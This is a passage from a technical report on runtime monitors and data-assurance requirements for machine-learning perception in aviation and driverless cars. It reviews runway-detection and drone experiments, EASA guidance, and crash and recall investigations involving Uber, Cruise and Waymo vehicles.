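Their envelope monitor checks six measurements from the aircraft's navigation sensors. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a path that descends at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and lies within 4 degrees of the centreline. Its roll and yaw may be up to 10 degrees either way, and its nose may be level or as much as 8 degrees down. These ranges describe a cone in front of the runway, and the monitor rejects any picture taken outside it. The declared envelope also requires clear daylight, but the monitor doesn't check for it because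 the picture collection had no weather records.

The distribution monitor compares each picture with the training pictures on four properties: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the grey levels are) and the amount of edges. For each property, Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to the values in the training pictures and set limits that exclude the extremes, for instance the outermost 1 per cent. The monitor rejects a picture if any of its four values falls outside the limits.

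The model-behaviour monitor checks values from inside the network. Whenever the network correctly found a runway in a training picture, the researchers recorded the values in the layer just before the output. They sorted these records into groups and stored the minimum and maximum of each value in each group, which define a box around the group. During use, the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

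Guérin and colleagues had used small photographs to test leaving the network's mistakes out of the boxes. With this change, a box monitor caught 77 per cent of errors instead of 75, and about 68 per cent of its rejections were still real errors.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues trained a small version of YOLOv5, a common object detector, on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways, all taken inside the cone. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 other runways, some taken outside the cone. A picture counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or if the overlap between its box and the true one was less than 70 per cent of the area the two cover together. Most researchers require 50 per cent.

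By this measure the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the pictures. A larger network or a looser rule would probably make the error rate much lower, so the comparison between monitors matters more than the error rate itself.

Let e(x) be 1 if the network gets picture x wrong, as in Pai's formula, and let m(x) be 1 if the monitor rejects x. For n pictures,

wrong answers left = (1/n) × Σ e(x) × (1 − m(x))

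right answers lost = (1/n) × Σ (1 − e(x)) × m(x)

Dario and colleagues report both quantities, and the shares in the table follow from them.

| Monitors | Pictures rejected | Wrong answers left, share of all pictures | Wrong among accepted pictures | Wrong among rejected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 20.2% | – |
| Envelope | 20.5% | 15.6% | 19.6% | 22.4% |
| Distribution | 19.1% | 16.1% | 19.9% | 21.5% |
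| Model behaviour | 10.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% | 37.7% |
| Envelope and model behaviour | 27.7% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 26.7% |
| All three | 40.8% | 10.5% | 17.7% | 23.8% |

Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8 per cent of the pictures and removed 48 per cent of the wrong answers. The reductions from the individual monitors nearly add up to the combined reduction, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But rejecting the same share of pictures at random would have removed about 40.8 per cent of the wrong answers, so most of the improvement came from answering less often. Of the accepted answers, 17.7 per cent were wrong, compared with 20.2 per cent without any monitor.

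The envelope monitor was hardly better than chance at catching the network's errors. The network was wrong on 22.4 per cent of the pictures taken outside the cone and on 19.6 per cent of those taken inside. The cone's limits are based on how aircraft land and evidently have little to do with the network's errors. Only the model-behaviour monitor rejected pictures on which the network was much more likely than average to be wrong.

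### Fog, blur and noise

In a second test, a program degraded the same pictures with changes in brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the envelope monitor could not react to these changes, even though fog is outside the declared envelope. The table gives results for five of the 15 cases as shares of all pictures.

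| Degradation | Wrong without a monitor | Distribution monitor: rejected | Distribution monitor: wrong answers left | Model-behaviour monitor: rejected | Model-behaviour monitor: wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% | 12.6% | 19.2% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 17.0% | 21.3% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% | 17.0% | 32.6% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 15.3% | 28.0% |
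| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 13.2% | 76.9% |

The distribution monitor did far better here than the model-behaviour monitor. In eight of the 15 cases it let through wrong answers on about 1 per cent of the pictures or fewer, but in each of those cases it rejected at least 94 per cent of the pictures. In light noise the network still got 68 per cent of the pictures right, but the monitor rejected nearly all of these correct answers.

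Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such pictures are rare in practice. That is reasonable for a faulty camera, but fog is a harder case because it can last for a whole approach and affect every aircraft that lands that morning. They do conclude that the system's availability, meaning how often it still gives an answer, is too low for safety-critical use.

The distribution monitor also depends on its four properties. With medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6 per cent of the pictures, yet the monitor rejected them about as often as clean ones, and the network was wrong on slightly more (40.6 per cent) of those the monitor accepted. The model-behaviour monitor did badly in heavy noise, rejecting more right answers than wrong ones, because noise disturbs the network's internal values, which are the monitor's only input. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering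 out clearly unfamiliar pictures before the network processes them.

### A flight test over a landing pad

An envelope monitor worked much better in a German Aerospace Center test, described by Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. The test used a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi. The drone carried a small network for detecting people on the landing area, represented by mannequins. The envelope allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and a camera tilt of up to 10 degrees, within a fenced part of an airfield. In 12 flights, the crew also deliberately broke these limits, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

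The researchers labelled 587 of the 6,993 pictures. Over all of these, the network found 51 per cent of the mannequins, and 74 per cent of its detections were correct. On the pictures taken inside the envelope, the figures were 87 and 96 per cent.

This counts against the strong form of the claim, because the detector worked within the declared limits and often failed outside them. The limits probably predicted failure better than the landing cone did because height and tilt determine how many pixels a person fills and from which side the camera sees them, and because the crew flew far beyond the limits. Flights just outside the envelope would have shown a smaller difference.

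Inside the envelope, the network still missed about one mannequin in eight. Somebody whose clothes blend into the concrete in one picture will usually blend in in the next, so the chance of missing them in three successive pictures is higher than the figure of about one in 450 that independent misses would give.

On the last flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres a second with the camera pointing straight down, so it met the limits on height, speed and tilt. Brightness, saturation and entropy were about the same as on the other flights, so a monitor built on those three properties would have missed the blur. Only the amount of edges revealed it, at no more than 0.01 compared with at least 0.1 without tape.

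### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Research on monitors usually tests whether they can tell pictures of a new kind from pictures like those in training. Guérin and colleagues had shown that even a perfect filter of this sort lets many errors through, and they also found that this test is a poor way to choose a monitor. They compared six monitors across 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar pictures. The monitors ranked differently on catching the network's errors than on detecting unfamiliar pictures. For example, a box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar pictures.

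Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why two popular methods fail even at detecting unfamiliarity. One treats an input as unfamiliar if the network is uncertain about it, but a network can be uncertain about an ordinary picture, such as one of a distant animal that might be a dog or a fox. The other measures how far an input's features inside the network are from those of the training data, but a familiar object can produce unusual features and a new object ordinary ones. Li and colleagues find that larger models and more data do not remove these errors.

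Confidence also becomes less reliable when conditions change. A selective classifier withholds its answer when its confidence is low. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tests such classifiers on artificial data and on cancer images from a hospital system that was not in the training data, and reports that they become "over-confidently wrong". The effect grows with the size of the change, so withholding low-confidence answers is a weaker safeguard against larger changes.

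How well some detectors work also depends on which part of the image the network uses. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, labelled foreign marks by colour in 11,355 images, many of them medical. For marks that are hard to detect, detectors typically did better when the mark resembled the part of the image that the network uses, for instance in colour. The effect remained when the researchers swapped the colours. An engineer who tests a monitor with marks of one colour may therefore overestimate how well it works.

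### When detection can be learned

Theorists have asked whether any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. If α is the share of unfamiliar inputs in use, a detector's risk is

(1 − α) × (share of familiar inputs rejected) + α × (share of unfamiliar inputs accepted)

Detection is learnable if, given enough familiar examples, a method's risk gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that detection is not learnable in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, and can be unlearnable even when they do not.

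Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, explain that the failure occurs because infinitely many boundaries fit any finite set of examples. They also show that if every unfamiliar input is farther than some known distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept exactly the inputs that lie within τ of a training example. This detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the number of examples grows.

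This rule is of limited use for pictures because, like the grid of test photographs, it needs far too many examples. The gap may also not exist. For example, a scooter rider looks much like a pedestrian, and any τ small enough to separate them would make the detector reject many ordinary pedestrians.

Fang and colleagues show theoretically that a model can learn to detect unfamiliar images when they clearly differ from the training images in both content and style, but they advise against expecting one method to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because the test collections happen to have properties that make detection easier.

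### Recent benchmarks

Recent benchmarks support that suspicion. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) uses labelling errors in ImageNet. Other researchers had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and failed to assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Human experts found that 655 of these definitely show something outside those classes. One, labelled in ImageNet as an electric ray, shows a Denison barb, which is a freshwater fish.

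Researchers usually set a detector's threshold so that it accepts 95 per cent of the familiar pictures, then measure how many unfamiliar ones get through. Every combination of network and detector let through at least 51 per cent of the 655 unfamiliar pictures. Among networks trained on ImageNet's labels, the lowest figure was 64.4 per cent. Suppose a system meets 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar and as hard to detect as these pictures. At 51 per cent, the detector would catch 49, miss 51 and wrongly reject 495 familiar inputs, about ten false alarms for each catch.

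These pictures are harder than a random sample of unfamiliar ones, because each had already misled the people who built ImageNet. But they closely resemble familiar things, as the scooter rider does, and a monitor on the road has to deal with such inputs too.

The choice of detector does not carry over between subjects either. *SABRE* (2026) reports that a detector called MCM scored 97.7 at recognizing unfamiliar nature photographs but 31.2 on images of human tissue, on a scale where guessing scores 50. On tissue, it tended to rate familiar images as less familiar than the unfamiliar ones. Detectors that model the density of the training data in feature space still performed well. When the paper's system weighted each detector by its measured reliability on the new subject, its score rose from 51.8 to 76.3, so some data from that subject helps considerably.

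*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) also found that the best detector changes with the subject, and that one "unfamiliar" collection contains a duplicate of an ImageNet picture. A detector that correctly accepted that picture would have lost points.

### What happens after a rejection

Rejecting an input makes a system safer only if the system can then do something safe. A car can often slow down and stop, but an airliner on approach cannot. At 140 knots, it covers the 3 nautical miles of the landing cone in about 77 seconds, and at the inner end it is about two seconds from the runway. It can climb away and try again, but in persistent fog the monitor will reject the next approach as well, so the aircraft needs a pilot or a landing aid that works without the camera.

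The air taxi has more options. Torens and colleagues list hovering and looking again, flying to another landing site and asking a remote pilot for help. These options can run out, for instance if false alarms close several landing sites at once. In their test, the monitor only informed the operator and had no connection to the autopilot. They also ask whether a system may return control to the learned model once conditions are back inside the envelope. Allowing this could make control switch back and forth near a limit, but forbidding it means one false alarm ends the model's use for that flight.

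The right fallback also depends on the cause of the rejection. If a camera is faulty, a backup sensor can supply the missing information. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network whose categories do not include dogs. The network cannot label the dog correctly even on a second look, so the recovery must not depend on a correct label. The four picture properties and the boxes do not distinguish these cases, so a system that relies on them needs a fallback that is safe for both.

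Hodge and colleagues ask developers to plan how they will assess what each alert means and correct its cause, in addition to planning the immediate reaction. Rejected inputs can then become new training data. When the monitor accepts an input that the network gets wrong, there is no alert, so developers learn of the error only if another sensor, a person or an accident reveals it.

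## Data requirements in aviation guidance for machine learning

Aviation authorities demand unusually detailed evidence about software, including structural coverage of its code, which is not a useful measure for a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment, is therefore trying to obtain comparable evidence from the data that engineers use to train and test a model. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose second issue came out in March 2024, lists what a developer would have to show. EASA uses the term learning assurance for the planned work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the component performs well enough, generalizes and is robust.

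### An envelope written for data

EASA uses two envelopes. The operational domain applies to the whole system and resembles the operating conditions that aircraft makers already write down. The operational design domain (ODD) applies only to the "AI/ML constituent", which is the learned model and the ordinary code or hardware directly around it. Engineers derive the ODD from the operational domain and add parameters that matter to the model, such as the brightness and contrast of a camera image or the blur that vibration causes.

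The ODD and the operational domain can have different limits. If a camera model performs badly in heavy rain, its developers can exclude heavy rain from the ODD while the aircraft continues to fly in it, as long as the rest of the system can work without the model. Occasionally the ODD is wider than the operational domain, because training on a wider range of conditions can improve the model.

EASA based its definition of an ODD for a learned component on SAE's, but added the distribution of each parameter within its range and the dependencies between parameters, so that the permitted range of one parameter can vary with the value of another.

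The list of parameters can still omit one that matters, such as air temperature in the takeoff example. EASA calls such cases novelty, in the same sense as Kaakai and colleagues, and asks developers to look for them. It also wants specialists in the aircraft system and in the learned component to review whether the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete. This review depends on the specialists' knowledge, and the process cannot prove that they have missed nothing.

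### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of conventional airborne software as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs up from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. EASA turns the V into a W because a learned model needs a round of training and checking before it goes onto an aircraft's computer.

| Part of the W | What the developer does |
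|---|---|
| First downward stroke | Write the requirements and the ODD, collect and label data, choose the kind of model and the training settings, train the model |
| First upward stroke | Check the trained model on test data |
| Second downward stroke | Convert the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's hardware |
| Second upward stroke | Check the converted model on the test data, integrate it with the sensors and other equipment, check the requirements |

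At the end, developers review their checks to confirm that the test data covered the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" and that they measured the model's performance across all pairs of ODD parameters.

Developers divide their data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data point with the other two. Ideally it comes from real operations, with synthetic data for situations such as flight at the edge of the flight envelope. If developers change the data or the training because of poor test results, they may need a new test set, since they have used the old one to improve the model.

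Developers must also trace each data set back to its sources and make every step in its preparation reproducible. This lets an auditor find out where an image came from and who labelled it, but not which part of the network implements a particular requirement.

### Completeness and representativeness

EASA wants the training, validation and test sets each to be complete and representative. To check completeness, developers can divide each parameter of the operational design domain (ODD) into ranges, which cuts the ODD into boxes, and count the data points in each box. A data set is representative if its important characteristics are distributed as they will be in use.

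In an invented example, a camera model finds the runway during landing, and its ODD has two parameters, light and weather. Its developers test it on 1,000 pictures, 250 for each combination of the two.

| Conditions | Test pictures | Share of real landings | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 250 | 72% | 1% |
| Day, rain | 250 | 8% | 4% |
| Dusk, dry | 250 | 18% | 3% |
| Dusk, rain | 250 | 2% | 20% |

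This test set is complete, since every box contains pictures, but it is not representative. Rain at dusk makes up a quarter of the pictures and only 2 per cent of landings. The average error rate on the test set is 7 per cent, but the rate in use would be

0.72 × 1% + 0.08 × 4% + 0.18 × 3% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 2%

The developers can make this correction because they know how common each combination is. They might not notice the opposite problem. A random sample of 100 real landings would be representative on average, but it has a 13 per cent chance of including no landing in rain at dusk, where the model performs worst.

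Both properties depend on the chosen parameters. All 250 pictures of rain at dusk could show the same airport without changing the count or the frequencies. EASA suggests standard statistical tests for comparing the distribution of simple quantities such as altitude or image brightness. For images, it warns that considering only such parameters "might be too shallow", noting for example that nobody can list every possible background. One alternative is a second program that estimates how likely a data set is to come from the intended distribution. Developers would check that it accepts familiar data sets and rejects unfamiliar ones. Detectors in the experiments with monitors had the same task, and they often failed on unfamiliar pictures that looked like familiar ones.

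EASA also expects that moving an approved model to another airport will change the ranges in the ODD but probably not add any parameters. The camera-trap results at new locations give reason to doubt this. But EASA requires new data and new testing after such a move, which would probably expose a large drop in performance whether or not the ODD had a parameter for the cause.

### Generalization and robustness

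Developers must also state a limit on how much worse the model may do in use than in development. EASA calls the difference the generalization gap. It gives a classic formula for the limit, which applies with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap < √( ( d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ) ) / n )

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of inputs that models in the family can label in every possible way. For a family with d of one million, ten million examples and δ = 0.05, the formula limits the gap only to 55 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. Lowering that limit to one point would take about 124 billion examples.

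EASA acknowledges that for large models such limits are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data. For now it suggests that developers derive a limit from the test set. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the model, but it requires many test examples.

Such limits hold only for the distribution the examples come from, so EASA treats complete and representative data as a prerequisite. If the test pictures are unrepresentative in a way nobody noticed, the calculation still produces a precise margin, but for the wrong distribution.

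For robustness, EASA distinguishes between ordinary disturbances and adverse conditions. A model is stable if a small change in an input, such as sensor noise, leads to only a small change in the output:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ  ⇒  ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

In this formula, δ is the size of the change in the input and ε is the largest acceptable change in the output. Developers must check stability across the whole ODD. They must also test the model in adverse conditions, including rare situations inside the ODD, inputs outside the training distribution and adversarial examples. EASA regards mathematical proof as promising, but notes that current methods seem limited to local evaluations. Proofs around individual images, such as those in the verification competitions, therefore meet only a tiny part of the stability requirement.

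### What the MLEAP project found

EASA's guidance leaves open how developers should measure several of these properties, so the agency commissioned research on the question. *MLEAP*, the 2024 final report by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, covers a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The researchers tried methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage such as dents and lightning strikes in photographs of aircraft, and collision avoidance using ACAS Xu.

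One study reviewed more than 80 references and found more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. Ideally a method would measure these factors one at a time, but none of the methods tested could isolate even some of them. All the methods gave imprecise information that experts had to interpret, and those tried on recorded speech were no help. The study still described the results as encouraging, because it rejected few methods and several together could structure an expert's assessment.

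Generalization bounds for moderately sized networks were tight enough to support confidence that test performance would hold on new data, but those for deep networks were inconclusive. Proofs of robustness were mostly local, except for some models with few inputs.

Galibert and colleagues recommend using the trained model's behaviour, along with the ODD, to improve the data set. That behaviour provides information about the data that does not depend on the developers' list of parameters. If a damage detector misses dents on one colour of paint, for example, its developers can discover that paint colour matters even though nobody listed it. A cluster of errors can thus reveal an omission, as an unused branch can in hand-written code, but it shows up only if the developers already have some test pictures with that paint.

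These findings support the weak form of the claim about envelopes, because experts must judge for a learned model what conventional developers can partly check in code. They count against the strong form for moderately sized networks, where the limits gave useful predictions.

### A coverage score for collision avoidance

Completeness is the easiest of these properties to turn into a number, at least for a system with few inputs. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a score:

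coverage = boxes that contain at least one tested state / all relevant boxes

The score has to reach 1. A lower score comes with a list of the empty boxes, which engineers can turn into new tests.

The example is VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its ODD has five parameters.

| Parameter | Range | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
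| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet a minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet a minute | 32, cut to 1 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine possibilities | 9, cut to 1 |

The full table gives 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers kept the other aircraft in level flight and merged the nine kinds of previous advice, which left 192,000. They then removed combinations that physically could not lead to a collision. If the other aircraft flies level, the altitude difference can shrink by at most 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second. With 10 seconds left, two aircraft whose altitudes differ by more than 633 feet cannot come within 100 feet of each other vertically. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart, which left 76,416 combinations.

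Their database held 1.97 million simulated states from earlier work, but these fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 boxes, or 3.36 per cent. After the reductions, they covered 2,001 of the 76,416 boxes, or 2.62 per cent. The researchers expected a low score because they had not designed the earlier simulations for coverage. Still, the example shows that a large data set can be far from complete. The remaining 74,415 boxes would be easy to fill, because a simulator can start an encounter in any state.

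The reductions deserve more scrutiny than the score. The paper describes them as conservative because they remove only combinations that are provably impossible or not critical. But two aircraft that are moving apart are safe only as long as they keep doing so. If the system wrongly told the lower aircraft to climb, it could make the encounter dangerous, and the score would not require a test of that state. Merging the previous advice causes a similar problem. In a system built like ACAS Xu, the previous advice helps determine which network is used, so a full score could leave some networks untested.

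The researchers note that a covered box shows only that somebody tested there, not that the model was right. They add that covering the inputs does not guarantee that the features a network computes internally are covered evenly. The network may compute very different features for two states in the same box, so a single correct answer there is weaker evidence than it would be for a branch of readable code.

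EASA's wording may not require such a strict score. The phrase "necessary level of completeness" leaves room for judgement, and the requirement to measure performance across pairs of parameters is much easier to meet. The boxes in the table give 19,280 combinations across all pairs of parameters, compared with 55 million across all parameters at once. Developers of a camera system with dozens of parameters could realistically cover the pairs but not every full combination. The German researchers offer grouping and likelihood filters for such systems, but have not yet demonstrated the method on one.

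### Limits and current status

EASA currently restricts the kinds of application it will accept. Aviation engineers give each item of software or hardware an assurance level from A, where failure would have the most serious consequences, to E, where it would have none.

| | Accepted for now | Excluded for now |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the system | Assisting people (Level 1) or working in a team with them (Level 2) | Advanced automation (Level 3) |
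| Assurance level, training on labelled data | C and below | A and B |
| Assurance level, training on unlabelled data | D and below | A, B and C |
| Changes to the model | Fixed at the time of approval | Learning during operation |
| Kind of training | Labelled or unlabelled examples | Reinforcement learning |

A Level 2 system may select and carry out actions by itself, but a person must be able to oversee and override it at any time. The ban on levels A and B applies to models of any size, including a small network that a verifier has checked on every input. EASA imposed the ban because it has little operational experience with the guidance and because methods for meeting some objectives at the highest levels don't exist yet. It says it will revisit the limits as it gains experience.

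The concept paper is not binding, though EASA can refer to it when it assesses a particular project. In November 2025 the agency moved towards formal rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and it planned a second notice for 2026. The accompanying industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but it is now due at the end of the year.

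### The case for restriction and layered defence

EASA expects that developers will not always be able to explain a model or meet every learning assurance objective, so besides setting data requirements, it wants other parts of the system to deal with the remaining risk. Developers must build in monitors that check whether inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution, whether outputs stay within the expected performance, and whether the model's confidence is high enough. If the remaining risk is still too high, they must add protection such as a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor rejects the output. The system must also record enough data for engineers to notice when conditions in service drift from those they assumed.

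Restricting the envelope works well if errors are concentrated in conditions that somebody has declared. In the invented runway example, excluding rain at dusk removes 2 per cent of landings but a fifth of the errors, so the error rate on the remaining landings falls from 2 to 1.6 per cent. If pilots then noticed and corrected nine out of ten of the remaining errors, uncorrected errors would occur in about 0.16 per cent of landings.

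Excluding the most critical functions also makes statistical evidence more practical. Testing cannot confirm the failure rates that Butler and Finelli considered for life-critical systems. But showing with 95 per cent confidence that a component fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes only about 300,000 hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could collect those hours in one year.

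The calculation for pilots assumes that they notice errors just as well when the model makes them, which is doubtful. Rain that hides the runway from a camera also makes it harder for the pilot to see, and people who rely on a usually correct system tend to check it less. EASA asks developers to design against this risk of over-reliance. Monitors may not help much either. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, three monitors together only slightly reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

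A conventional backup is a much stronger layer if it works on a different principle from the learned component. A radio landing signal, for example, doesn't depend on the camera's view, so an unfamiliar image cannot mislead both. EASA allows for requiring that the protection be independent of the learned component. The case for layered defence is therefore strongest at airports that already have such a signal. A camera that finds the runway would be more useful at a small airfield without one, but the pilot's own view might be the only independent check there.

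## Crash investigations and recalls of automated vehicles

Aviation authorities currently keep learned components out of the most critical functions, but driverless cars that depend on learned models already carry passengers on American roads. Two federal agencies publish records of crashes and defects. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and recommends changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, investigates possible defects and publishes the recall reports that manufacturers file. A recall of a driverless fleet usually means a software update.

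Three questions apply to each case: whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), which step failed (detecting an object, classifying it, predicting its movement or deciding what to do), and whether engineers wrote that step by hand or a model learned it. If this report's argument is right, some cars should fail inside the ODD, in a learned step, on an input unlike the training data. NHTSA and the manufacturers mean the same thing by ODD, since NHTSA adopted SAE's definition in its questions to Waymo.

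### The death in Tempe in 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs how the software classified Herzberg in the seconds before the crash and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
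|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The car was inside its operating domain. Uber let the system drive only on routes the company had mapped, and the car was on one of them, on a dry road, at about the 45 mph speed limit. It detected Herzberg early, when she was roughly 110 metres away.

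The failure began with classification, which a learned model presumably performed. A person walking a bicycle across a dark road between junctions may well have been new to that model. But several design choices made the errors much worse. The software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, it also discarded the object's earlier positions and restarted its prediction, so it never detected that the woman was steadily crossing the road.

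When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, a built-in delay prevented hard braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake unnecessarily. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it would have slowed to about 17 mph by the point of impact.

The delay was a hand-written rule, and the treatment of pedestrians and the discarding of earlier positions probably were too. An engineer could have found all three by reading the design, just as a reader would notice the risky division in the speed limiter. The Tempe crash therefore only partly supports the argument. An unfamiliar input confused what was probably a learned component, but the collision happened because of how hand-written rules handled that confusion.

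### A bending bus and a towed pickup

In March 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, braked too late and ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph. Cruise explained that its software had predicted the bus's movement from its front section, and kept doing so after the rear section had hidden the front from view.

That December, two Waymo cars in Phoenix, minutes apart, hit the same pickup, which a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. Waymo attributed the collisions to a wrong prediction of where the pickup would go, and recalled its software. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists this recall and another over how the cars detected and responded to poles.

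Both collisions happened in ordinary city traffic inside the domain, and both cars had detected the vehicle they hit but mispredicted how it would move. Companies in this field generally use learned models for prediction, but neither company said in its public explanation that the faulty part was learned. Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, so only the view of this one was unusual. The pickup is the best example here of a new input inside the domain, because no ordinary ODD lists trucks towed backwards at an angle.

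The second Waymo car repeated the mistake because it ran the same software, much as the backup flight-planning program in Britain failed on the same plan as the main one. A fleet of identical cars can repeat one error many times before anyone installs a fix.

### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody in the driver's seat stopped for one in Georgia. According to NHTSA, it then drove around the front of the bus and past the stop arm, close to children who were getting off. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported that Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the incident an "edge case".

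NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, gives Waymo's explanation of why a car yielding to a school bus could drive on. The software had long included features that kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car yielding to a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions. It corrected the software between 5 and 17 November.

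These cars were inside their operating domain and had recognized the buses well enough to stop or slow down for them. Their decision was based on a wrong prediction. The filing does not state whether the prediction and decision software was learned or hand-written.

The fault also appeared only after an update, although the feature that set the cars moving was old. Similarly, the flight plan that stopped the British flight-planning program would not have done so before the supplier rewrote the program. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but all on earlier releases, so the update weakened that record as evidence whether or not the ODD changed.

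In January 2026, after the correction, a person caused a similar failure. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. In clear daylight in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. The software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus during that stop. Koopman has remote assistance in mind for rare situations, but here the car was right to stop and the assistant answered wrongly.

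On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article based on the filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the correction. NHTSA withheld the totals, and the query does not establish that the correction failed.

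The correction could have greatly reduced how often these incidents happened even if most of them came after it. The first known incident of this kind came only eight weeks before the end of the update, and perhaps 35 school weeks then passed before the query. If there had been 20 incidents before the end of the update and 30 after, for example, 60 per cent would have followed the correction, but the weekly number would have fallen from 2.5 to about 0.9. NHTSA's statement shows that the problem continued, which is serious, but it does not show that the correction was useless. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holidays, and violations lead to citations only if somebody notices them.

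### Flood water that the software had detected

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The defect, which affected 3,791 vehicles, is that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting such water.

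The ODD that Waymo published in 2026 allows all rain and excludes widespread snow and ice, so a road flooded by rain is not outside it. Flooding may have been rare in the training data, but the software had detected the danger, so a failure to recognize an unfamiliar scene does not explain this case. The wrong decision could have come from a learned driving policy, a hand-written rule that stopping on a fast road is dangerous, or a threshold set too high. The filing does not include the cause.

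### Closed lanes on freeways

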